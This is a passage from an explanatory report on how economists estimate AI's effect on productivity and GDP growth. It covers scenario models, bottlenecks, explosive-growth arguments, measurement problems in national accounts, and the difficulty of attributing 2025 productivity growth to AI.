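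| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

None of the inputs differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply. If Acemoglu had changed only his first input to 60%, his estimate would have been about 2%. That input is one of the hardest to establish, because exposure ratings vary greatly with the software that raters assume.

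For the second input, Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel ask which tasks would be profitable to automate. The diffusion term that Korinek and colleagues use instead measures how often people use AI, so the two inputs can't simply be swapped.

Neither 2024 estimate comes near the thresholds for transformative AI. Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI would raise annual TFP growth by about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 1% to 1.7%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call AI transformative only if it raises TFP growth to at least three times the historical average.

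### Why GDP can rise more than productivity

Korinek and colleagues put the formula's inputs into a larger model of the American economy that also includes investment, unemployment and research. The table gives their three scenarios for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task, in logs | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
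| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP because investment increases. When AI takes over a task, the work moves from people to chips and other equipment. This raises demand for capital and the return its owners earn, so they build more capital.

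In the substantial scenario, higher TFP adds 0.031 to log GDP. The capital stock is 0.129 higher in logs, and capital receives about 42% of income, so the extra capital adds another 0.054. Higher unemployment subtracts about 0.005. The total is 0.080, or an 8.3% increase in GDP.

The result therefore depends on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in what owners earn from renting out capital increases the capital stock by 3%, which makes GDP in the extreme scenario 32.4% higher. With the same AI abilities and adoption, GDP would be 21.3% higher if the stock grew by only 1%, and 43.3% higher if investors supplied any amount of capital at the usual return.

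The scenarios would also satisfy different definitions. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the substantial scenario as one in which AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030. Yet American GDP grows by only 5.4%, which is below Nadella's 10%, and TFP grows by 2.3%, against 1% without AI, which is below Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold. In the extreme scenario, TFP grows by 7.3%, which would meet that threshold if it lasted. GDP growth passes 10%, but only in the United States, and is still about half of Cotra's 30%.

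The model leaves out forces that could raise or lower growth. In the model, robots do not improve rapidly, which is largely why the scenarios stop at 2030. It has no recessions, financial crises or political responses, and falling employment does not reduce demand for what firms sell. It also excludes the boost to demand from building data centres.

AI-driven research adds almost nothing either. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take decades to accumulate. The scenarios also assume how fast AI improves, so new ideas don't make AI better in the model. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one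 understated what the data already showed.

### Why slow tasks limit output

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small savings but can badly overstate large ones, because tasks depend on each other. A house needs both a design and a builder, and an unlimited supply of designs does not put up any walls. Economists call such tasks complements. The usual formula for two of them is the one that Growiec and colleagues use for human and machine work, without the weights and with (σ − 1)/σ in place of ω:

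Y = (Y₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is total output, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of the other. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, though published estimates range from below 1 to above it. At 0.5 the formula simplifies to:

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

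In a hypothetical economy, 50 workers design houses and 50 build them, each doing one unit of work. Output is 1 / (1/50 + 1/50), or 25. AI then makes design 100 times faster. If nobody changes jobs, output rises to 1 / (1/5,000 + 1/50), or 49.5, just under double. If most designers retrain as builders, output can reach 82.6, or 3.3 times the original. Applying Hulten's theorem would give a tenfold increase, because the calculation keeps design at its original half of all spending.

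| Design becomes | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if workers move freely | Prediction from Hulten's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.33 times | 1.37 times | 1.41 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.8 times | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times faster | 2.0 times | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Instant and free | 2 times | 4 times | No limit |

As design gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but not enough to stop its share of spending from falling. Further improvements in design then add less and less to growth. This is also why TFP rises by 13.4% in the extreme scenario, not the 15.5% that the basic formula gives.

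Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to American economic history. In their account, firms hand a task to machines when the machines become as cheap as people, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity on a task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of TFP growth from then through 2023 would not have happened.

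They also use the model to project growth under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060, though only after machines have taken over the last tasks that people do slowly. Infinite income is impossible, so the second result indicates when the model stops being usable.

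These results are preliminary, and one important input is weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". Their fast case may also be too slow if AI improves faster than computers did. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in the fast case rises to 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen earlier.

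Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth cannot accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of such bottlenecks. A system could therefore outperform people at most tasks, as OpenAI's charter requires of AGI, while the remaining tasks kept growth well below Cotra's threshold.

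### The case for explosive growth

Explosive growth means that the growth rate keeps rising, even if it starts low. The main argument for it is that AI could let an economy build workers as it now builds machines. Today, a country that doubles its machines without adding people gets much less than double the output, because it has too few people to work with the new machines. If AI and robots could do all the work, investment would add workers as well as machines, so doubling the investment could double output.

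Suppose that machines do everything. Then:

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Korinek and colleagues assume that capital is worth 3.5 years of output and loses 5% of its value annually, so a dollar of capital now goes with about $0.29 of output a year. If society invested 20% of output, growth of 30% would require $1.75 of output per dollar of capital, about six times today's figure. If it invested half, $0.70 would be enough. Growth this fast therefore requires machines that replace workers and are also very productive for their price.

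*Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, describes how automated research could lead to such growth. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarizes the mechanism as a new version of an old feedback loop. For much of history, more ideas supported more people, who had more ideas. With AI, more ideas would lead to more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. This loop could run faster because a society can build data centres much more quickly than it can raise and educate children.

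The main obstacle to explosive growth is that ideas get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues estimate that a permanent 1% increase in research eventually raises the stock of ideas by only 0.35%. If that raised output by 0.35%, and research received its usual share of output, the next round would add about 0.12% and the one after that 0.04%, so the gains would fade out. For growth to explode, each round has to produce a larger gain than the one before.

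In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Korinek, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden found that automating research can overcome diminishing returns in two ways. Progress in one field can speed up research in others, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. Higher output can also pay for more research. In monetary terms, growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

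Nobody has settled whether the real economy would meet this condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves estimating this, with the economic feedback included, to future work.

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of whether AI could speed up its own software development without more chips or human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) argues that this requires AI both to do more kinds of research tasks and to get more research out of each chip. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks it cannot do hold back progress, and if it only learns more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work.

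Progress keeps accelerating only if the return on each kind of improvement exceeds 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for ability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the plausible range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also puts the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, about 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for producing more chips alone. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth towards a vertical asymptote, where a quantity becomes infinite on a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. He adds that progress can be faster than exponential without reaching such a point.

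These estimates concern AI progress, not GDP. Much better software would raise the share of tasks that AI can affect and the gain on each, but adoption could remain low. Explosive growth across the economy needs AI and robots to do nearly every task in production and research. It also needs investors to fund a rapid increase in the number of those systems, and returns to research large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

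The same line of work includes Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), and *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model for studying AI automation and the economy together. Jones and Tonetti cite the review and Davidson's report as showing that growth could explode if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas. They accept that this is possible in theory, and growth also explodes in their own fast case.

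Bottlenecks are a weaker objection to this argument than they may seem, because a boom can last a very long time before they end it. In the example of designers and builders, half of the original work still needed people, and output could rise no more than fourfold. If only a tenth still needed people and everyone moved into that work, output could rise up to 100-fold by the same formula. At 30% growth a year, a 100-fold rise would take over 17 years.

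But the limit is very sensitive to σ. If s is the share of work that still needs people:

maximum output = original output / s^(1/(1 − σ))

With a tenth of the work left and a σ of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the maximum is about 18 times the original output. Economists estimate σ from past changes in technology and occupations, none of which involved machines taking over 90% of people's work, so they can't be confident that σ would stay the same if that happened.

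### Whether double-digit growth could come soon

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI could in theory make growth explode, and they expect its capabilities to keep improving very fast. They still think that growth above 10% in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

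They recommend thinking about how rich a country will become before choosing a growth rate. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6% a year, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and 100 times as large in 30. The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues has almost exactly this growth rate, since its 15.4% is a logarithmic rate equal to about 16.6% in ordinary terms. The exercise is a useful check on careless forecasts, but if a tenfold increase seems absurd, that is not evidence that it won't happen.

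Their main argument is that double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Customers can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

The assumption about spending applies the bottleneck argument to consumers. Suppose AI makes software and legal advice almost free, and people spend the savings on land, live performances and care from other people. The automated industries could grow enormously while their share of spending shrank. Total growth would then depend mostly on industries that AI had barely changed. A supporter of explosive growth could reply that robots will eventually provide many of these services too, but that is much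 less likely within 10 years than within 50.

Growth could reach double digits for a short period even without the assumption about research. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it reaches 15.4% with almost no contribution from new ideas, because AI spreads quickly and investors build a great deal of capital. The scenario doesn't show that such growth is likely, because it assumes rapid improvement in AI, which Anthropic thinks would probably require AI to improve itself. But it suggests that fast adoption and plentiful capital could matter more than automated science in the first few years.

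Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win the bet and still be wrong about double-digit growth, for example if growth reached 12% in 2032.

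## What do the national accounts miss?

Official statistics will settle Moll and Imas's bet on American growth, but they are an imperfect measure of what AI does for people. GDP leaves out most of the benefit of free services, nearly all unpaid work at home and much of what firms spend on reorganising. Statisticians also struggle to measure the price of something that improves as fast as AI. Most of these problems make growth look slower than it is, but on realistic estimates they are too small to hide growth of 10% a year.

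### Free services and unpaid work

GDP counts a service at the price people pay, even if it is worth more to them. If someone values a free chatbot at $50 a month, using it adds nothing to household spending. The $50 is consumer surplus, economists' term for the value users get beyond what they pay.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated this surplus with a survey of about 1,900 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money, which they picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gave them a demand curve, and the area under it gave an average value of $124.50 a month. Then:

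$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = about $172 billion a year

The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025. By July 2026 the surplus had reached $183 billion, according to *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that tracks the estimate. The latest increase came from new users, as the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

A minority of users who value AI highly account for much of the total estimated value. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. The calculation ignores any value above $500, which lowers the estimate, but survey respondents may ask for more than they would accept in cash, which would raise it.

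For comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue from these tools in 2025. GDP therefore leaves out most of their value to consumers. The effect on growth is much smaller, because it depends only on the increase in surplus. Surplus rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, or about 0.2% of an American GDP of roughly $30 trillion, so counting it would have raised growth by about 0.2 percentage points. Even this comparison favors AI, because it adds the consumer surplus from AI but not from other products, which GDP also leaves out.

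Another approach is to value free services at what they cost to provide, as statisticians already do for much of government. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026) take this approach in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*. They treat free services as barter, which users receive in exchange for watching advertisements, handing over data or trying a product that the company hopes to sell them. Including all free content for consumers, from television to chatbots, would have raised American growth by 0.22 percentage points a year between 2022 and 2025, compared with 0.09 between 1995 and 2022. They think AI probably explains the increase.

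Free digital content is only about 3% of the economy by production cost, but Americans spend nearly a third of their time online. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that weighting this content by time would make measured productivity grow much faster. They reject that approach because GDP weights everything else by what it costs to produce.

GDP also leaves out almost all unpaid work at home. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied browsing on the home computers of over 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. People who adopt ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, so the researchers predicted adoption from the websites each household had visited in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They estimated that adopters spent as much time as before on productive tasks such as studying and looking for jobs, but far more on leisure browsing.

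Blank and colleagues inferred from these changes that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. They had to use an economic model because they could see how long people spent online but not what people achieved in that time. The data also exclude phones. The estimated increase in leisure browsing is more than fourfold, which is hard to believe as a typical effect, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

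Using AI at home can reduce GDP. If a couple plan their holiday with a free chatbot instead of paying a travel agent $200, they get the same holiday and GDP is $200 lower until they spend the money on something else. Korinek and colleagues leave household production out of their scenarios for 2030. Adding a separate value for it to the $172 billion would count it twice, since the survey behind that figure already asked people what AI was worth to them for all purposes.

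Any estimate of the value of unpaid time also depends heavily on the hourly rate used. Nakamura and colleagues estimated that what Americans posted online for free in 2016 was worth $2.5 trillion at a professional programmer's hourly rate, but only $113 billion if an hour was valued at the free programming people get in return for an hour of watching television advertisements.

### How falling prices become real output

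Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If spending on a product doubles and its price halves, real output has quadrupled. This is easy for wheat, because a tonne of wheat is much the same every year. When a product keeps improving, statisticians have to decide how much of a change in its price reflects a change in quality.

Lighting is the classic example. The economist William Nordhaus argued that people buy candles, oil and bulbs for the light they give, so he tracked the price of a given quantity of light over the centuries. It fell far more than conventional price indices showed, because those indices mostly followed the price of each kind of lamp or fuel and missed the savings when people switched to a better one. Suppose a candle and an electric bulb cost the same per hour, but the bulb is 100 times as bright (invented numbers). An index that treats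 an hour of lighting as the product shows no change when a household switches to the bulb, although the price per unit of light has fallen by 99%.

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) did something similar for AI. They started with the price of the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. At a fixed level of performance, the price of processing a given amount of text fell by about 97% a year, so each year a dollar bought 35 times as much. But answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, and customers pay by length. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives 16, so the price of a comparable answer fell by about 94% a year.

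American spending on AI computing rose to 2.42 times its previous level in 2025. If a dollar also bought 16 times as much, the real output of AI models rose about 39-fold in a year. An index that did not adjust for improvements in the models would have risen only about 2.4-fold.

Nakamura and colleagues estimated that the price of AI content fell by 41% a year relative to other prices. They based their index on the cost of cloud computing and the growth of the datasets that developers use to train models. By that index, a dollar buys 1.7 times as much each year, compared with 16 times by the other index. Neither index measures how useful the output is. A model that scores higher on a benchmark may be little more useful to someone who only wants help with emails.

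Statisticians may also misread price rises. Carollo and colleagues found that American software prices had risen, possibly in part because companies had added AI features. If an office program costs 10% more because it can now draft reports, at least some of the increase pays for a better product. Statisticians who treat the whole increase as inflation will underestimate real output. Brookings points out that when a company adds AI features without changing the price, the time users save may not appear in measured output at all.

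The effect on GDP is much smaller than a 39-fold increase suggests, because businesses use most AI output to make other things. GDP counts only final products, to avoid counting flour once on its own and again in the price of bread. If a law firm's AI becomes 16 times cheaper, real GDP rises only if the firm provides more or better legal services, or frees people and equipment to produce something else. Korinek and McKelvey calculated that if all the quality improvements passed directly into final output, American growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 percentage points higher in 2025. They present these figures as an upper bound and don't claim that mismeasurement of AI already has a material effect on headline growth.

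### Investment that nobody records

When a company buys a machine, the national accounts count the spending as investment. But if its staff spend a year redesigning their work around AI, statisticians usually record only the wages and the drop in sales, even though the redesign will be useful for years. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies build these unrecorded assets and too high once they benefit from them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

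Imagine a company with 100 workers who produce 100 units of output a year. In the first period, ten of them stop producing and reorganise the business around AI. In the second, they return to their old jobs, and the new methods raise output to 103.

| | Before | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods sold | 100 | 90 | 103 |
| Unrecorded investment, at cost | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| True output | 100 | 100 | 103 |
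| Measured productivity growth | | −10% | +14.4% |
| True productivity growth | | 0% | +3% |

Measured growth is 10 points too low in the first period and about 11 points too high in the second. Measured total factor productivity also stays slightly too high afterwards, because statisticians who don't know about the capital attribute all 3 extra units of output to efficiency. If an investment of 10 normally earns 2 a year, then 2 of those units are an ordinary return on capital and only 1 is a gain in efficiency.

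Across an economy, some companies are always reorganising while others are already benefiting. If unrecorded investment stays at 2% of GDP, measured output is too low but measured growth is about right. Measured growth is too low only while this investment is rising as a share of GDP. An increase from 1% to 2% of GDP within a year would lower measured growth by about one percentage point.

The J-curve reasonably explains why a useful technology might not raise productivity for years, but it is easy to abuse because low productivity can be read as a sign that companies are still investing, and high productivity as a sign that the investment is paying off. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, Brynjolfsson, who co-founded an AI consulting firm, read the strong productivity growth he estimated for 2025 as a sign of the payoff. To test that reading,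 economists would need a separate estimate of how much companies had spent on reorganising.

The national accounts already include part of AI's intangible investment. Since 2008, international accounting rules have treated research and development as investment, and Korinek and McKelvey argue that the same logic covers the cost of training a model. The J-curve therefore applies mainly to the companies that use AI, and less to those that build it.

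### Why estimates of the data-centre boom differ so much

GDP equals consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. Statisticians subtract imports because the other categories include goods made abroad. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $1 billion and spends $600 million of that on imported chips (invented numbers). Investment rises by $1 billion and imports by $600 million, so GDP rises by $400 million. The chips' output adds to GDP later if customers pay for it.

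Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only 4% of GDP (Fortune, 2025). Mint noted that such calculations do not deduct imported equipment such as chips. *Economists debate AI’s impact on US GDP growth* (Ovide, 2026) found that some economists attributed half or more of growth in 2025 to AI spending, while others considered its effect minimal. They disagreed mainly over how to treat imports.

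The 92% share was also high because growth was low. The economy grew at an annual rate of only 1.2% in the first half of 2025, according to an early estimate cited by the think tank CEPR, so 92% of growth was about 1.1 percentage points. That would have been 39% of growth in 2024, when the economy grew by 2.8%. If 70% of the equipment and software was imported (again an invented figure), the boom's net contribution in early 2025 would fall to about 0.3 points, or 28% of growth.

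Imports were unusually erratic at the time, subtracting 4.66 percentage points from growth in the first quarter and adding 5.18 in the second. When some components of GDP subtract heavily from growth, others can account for 90% or even 200% of the total, so a component's share of growth is not very informative by itself.

A share of growth also doesn't show what would have happened without the boom. Fortune reported that Furman himself doubted the economy would have stopped growing without it. Some of the builders, electricity and money used for data centres would have gone to other projects. Furman's category also includes computers and software that have nothing to do with AI.

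GDP correctly includes spending on building data centres, because that is production, but the spending is not evidence of what AI can do.

### Why abundance can leave growth moderate

An economy produces many different things, so statisticians have to weight them to get a single growth rate, and they use prices as weights. When AI makes something abundant, its price usually falls and so does its weight.

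American statisticians calculate growth once with last year's prices and once with this year's, then take the geometric mean of the two. They repeat this every year and chain the results together. In the invented economy below, each year AI produces ten times as many answers as the year before, and the price of an answer falls by 95%. Output of everything else grows by about 2% a year, at a constant price of $1.

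| Year | AI answers | Price of an answer | Everything else | AI's share of spending | Real growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $1 | 90 | 10% | |
| 1 | 100 | $0.05 | 92 | 5.2% | 43% |
| 2 | 1,000 | $0.0025 | 94 | 2.6% | 25% |
| 3 | 10,000 | $0.000125 | 96 | 1.3% | 14% |
| 4 | 100,000 | $0.00000625 | 98 | 0.6% | 8% |

In the first year, output grows 92% at the old prices and 7% at the new ones, which the chained index averages to 43%. Growth then slows every year, although AI output keeps growing tenfold a year. The economy meets Nadella's test of 10% growth in each of the first three years but not in the fourth. Over all four years, output rises about 1,000-fold at the original prices, 2.2-fold by the chained index, and 10% at the final prices.

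The largest of these figures is no more accurate than the others. Once people have 100,000 answers, another is worth very little to them, and they still have only 9% more housing, food and everything else. Valuing modern computing at 1960 prices gives an absurdly large GDP for the same reason. But the smallest figure can also be misleading, since free expert advice on any subject could change a society deeply without affecting its spending much.

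The argument applies even if machines do all the work that people do today. If people spent most of their savings on things that AI cannot make abundant, such as land in city centres, those things would dominate the index, and measured growth could be moderate in a country where nobody needed a job. Growth could be faster if robots also produced many new goods that people wanted to spend heavily on.

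A product's weight in the economy falls only if its price falls faster than its use grows. That has not happened with AI. Korinek and McKelvey put spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023 and $219 billion in 2025, so its weight was rising quickly. They compare AI with semiconductors, which kept a modest and fairly stable share of GDP for decades while improving enormously. AI may do the same later, but a falling weight cannot explain why it had so little effect on growth in 2026.

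### Could mismeasurement hide 10% growth?

American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015, just as smartphones and social media were spreading, and some people blamed the statistics. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that without the slowdown, GDP in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion, or 15%, higher. If the slowdown were only a measurement problem, each American would have been enjoying $8,400 a year in unrecorded benefits that did not exist in 2004.

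Other evidence did not fit the idea that unmeasured gains from digital technology explained the productivity slowdown. The largest published estimate of the internet's consumer surplus, which put a generous value on people's time, came to less than a third of the missing output. To account for that output, productivity in the industries behind digital technology would have had to rise by 363% in 11 years. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that used or produced more digital technology.

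Syverson also compared GDP with gross domestic income, which adds up what people and companies earn. The two should be equal, but if companies were paying staff to make products that they gave away, measured income would exceed measured output. Income did exceed output, by an average of 0.4% of GDP. But the gap had opened in 1998, when productivity was growing fast, and it came from high profits rather than wages.

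The same test is much harder to pass for the claim that the accounts are missing rapid growth from AI. Suppose American output grew by 10% in 2026 but the accounts recorded only the 2.3% that the IMF forecast. Statisticians would have missed about $2.3 trillion of output in one year, more than 30 times the latest annual increase in consumer surplus from generative AI. If the same thing happened the next year, the missing output would exceed 15% of GDP, the gap that Syverson found implausible after more than a decade.

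Only the upper bound for quality improvements is close to this size. It doubled from 2 points in 2024 to 4 in 2025. If it doubled again, to 8 points in 2026, true growth could be about 10%. But that requires companies to turn every improvement in AI into a matching amount of final output, and in software, at least, coding activity has risen far more than releases. Adding the surplus from free chatbots would not raise the figure much, because Korinek and McKelvey estimate AI output from computing power, which already includes free use.

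Korinek and McKelvey think mismeasurement could become much larger. Chips and the internet helped people work, so their benefits were limited by what people could do with them. AI may remove that limit by replacing the people. But Korinek and McKelvey also expect AI's price to fall more slowly once that happens, because customers would compare it with wages instead of with last year's model. Much more of AI's output would then appear in GDP, possibly suddenly.

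Syverson's test is weaker against the argument about index weights, because that argument does not depend on missing data. Statisticians could record every price and quantity correctly and still report moderate growth in a world that AI had transformed. A forecaster who expects this should choose a different test in advance.

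## How can an economic change be attributed to AI?

Even perfect statistics would record only what happened. To show that AI caused a change, economists also need to know what the same economy would have done without AI:

effect of AI on growth = actual growth − growth without AI

Attributing growth to AI requires estimating how much the economy would have grown without it, which nobody can observe. Suppose, in an invented example, that American output grows by 4% in a year. AI added two percentage points if output would have grown by 2% without it, but nothing if output would have grown by 4% anyway because a recession had just ended. The official figures would be identical in both cases.

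Economists estimate what the economy would have been like without AI by using comparisons such as growth before ChatGPT, industries that use little AI, or workers who don't use it. A comparison isolates AI's effect only if AI is the only relevant difference, and other relevant differences nearly always exist.

"Without AI" can also mean different things. It could mean an economy in which nobody built data centres for AI, or one in which companies built them but the models turned out to be useless, so that investment was the same for a while but no labour was saved. A definition that names AI as the cause has to specify which of these economies is the comparison.

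### Productivity growth in 2025: near zero or 2.7%?

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes his argument, which rested on new official employment figures. According to Fortune, these lowered the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output had stayed strong with fewer workers than previously estimated, so each worker must have produced more.

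The revision removed 403,000 jobs from a total of roughly 159 million, which raises output per worker by about 0.25% by the end of the year. Brynjolfsson also cited growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter, but the official estimate, released a few days later, was only 1.4%, Mint reported. Using the lower figure reduces average output for 2025 by 0.14%, because it affects only one quarter, but it reduces growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 by almost 0.6 percentage points.

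Mint estimated productivity growth of about 1.9% for 2025, based on the growth of real GDP and total hours worked. It compared this with a long-run average of about 2%, so productivity growth looked ordinary. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether normal growth is 1.4% or 2%, since growth of 2% is an improvement only on the lower figure.

The official annual average for productivity growth in business outside farming fell between these two estimates, but it kept changing. *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, a copy of the first release in the trade publication Used Car News, gives 2.2% for the annual average and 2.8% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. *Productivity Increased in Q4*, also in Used Car News, gives revised figures of 2.1% and 2.5%. In November the statisticians revised the annual average again, this time up to 2.3%, as the Polish business daily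 Parkiet reported in *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

The lowest reading comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, whose research put underlying productivity gains close to zero. The bank's best-known measure starts from total factor productivity, which already leaves out the contribution of extra equipment, and makes one more adjustment:

utilisation-adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilisation

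Utilisation is how hard firms work the people and machines they already have. A restaurant that fills its empty tables serves more meals per cook, even though its cooking methods haven't changed. Suppose output per hour rises by 2%, with extra equipment accounting for 1.2 percentage points and busier workers and machines for 0.7. That leaves 0.1 percentage points for better methods.

| Measure of American productivity in 2025 | Growth | What it includes |
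|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson's estimate, February 2026 | 2.7% | Better methods, extra equipment, harder use of both, and an early figure for fourth-quarter output |
| GDP and total hours, February 2026 | About 1.9% | The same three sources of growth, for the whole economy |
| Official annual average, as of November 2026 | 2.3% | The same three sources, for business outside farming |
| San Francisco Fed's underlying measure | Near zero | Mainly better methods |

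AI may have contributed to growth even if the result is near zero. If a company buys servers to run AI and its staff then produce more, the calculation credits at least part of the gain to capital. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board note, that economists may assign AI's gains to the wrong one of these categories. Even the 2.7% would not show that AI caused the growth, because output per worker can rise for many reasons.

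### Other explanations for the same figures

Average productivity rises when the least productive workers leave, even if nobody becomes more productive. If 90 people each produce $100 an hour and 10 each produce $40, the average is $94. If five of the 10 leave, the average rises to about $96.84, a gain of 3%, while total output falls by 2.1%. Something like this happened in the United States in 2025, when stricter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction. A sharp fall in temporary employment had a similar effect.

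Slow hiring is weak evidence of automation for the same reason. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr pointed out that job creation and labour force growth were both near zero in 2025 (Barr 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*). Employers can't add many workers if few new people are looking for work. Keynes suggests in *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?* that uncertainty about tariffs may also have made companies reluctant to hire.

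The business cycle also affects productivity. Companies often keep skilled staff through a weak year, so output per hour falls, then recovers when orders return. The 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 had a similar effect on a smaller scale. It lowered GDP growth in the fourth quarter, and growth then rises when offices reopen. The shutdown also delayed the third-quarter productivity figures by two months, according to The Productivity Institute.

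Data revisions can change the apparent effect of AI without any change in the economy. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025. The output estimates did not change, so measured productivity rose. The economist Alex Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI's gains were not yet visible in national data. That month he updated the article to say that the new figures showed signs of them. He was right to follow the data, but a later revision could remove those signs.

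### Timing and industry data

The timing of the recent rise in productivity growth is the best evidence against attributing most of it to AI. Carollo and colleagues concluded in a November 2026 Federal Reserve staff paper that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth "appear to be small so far", and that most of the recent increase predates generative AI. They still expect large effects eventually. They completed most of the analysis in June, so the paper largely leaves out the second half of the year.

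An increase that began before generative AI must have had another cause at first. AI may since have replaced that cause, in which case growth would look steady even though its source had changed. We can't tell from the annual figures whether this happened. After revisions, productivity grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, and it rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth slowed while AI models improved greatly and more firms began using them, but it might have slowed more without AI.

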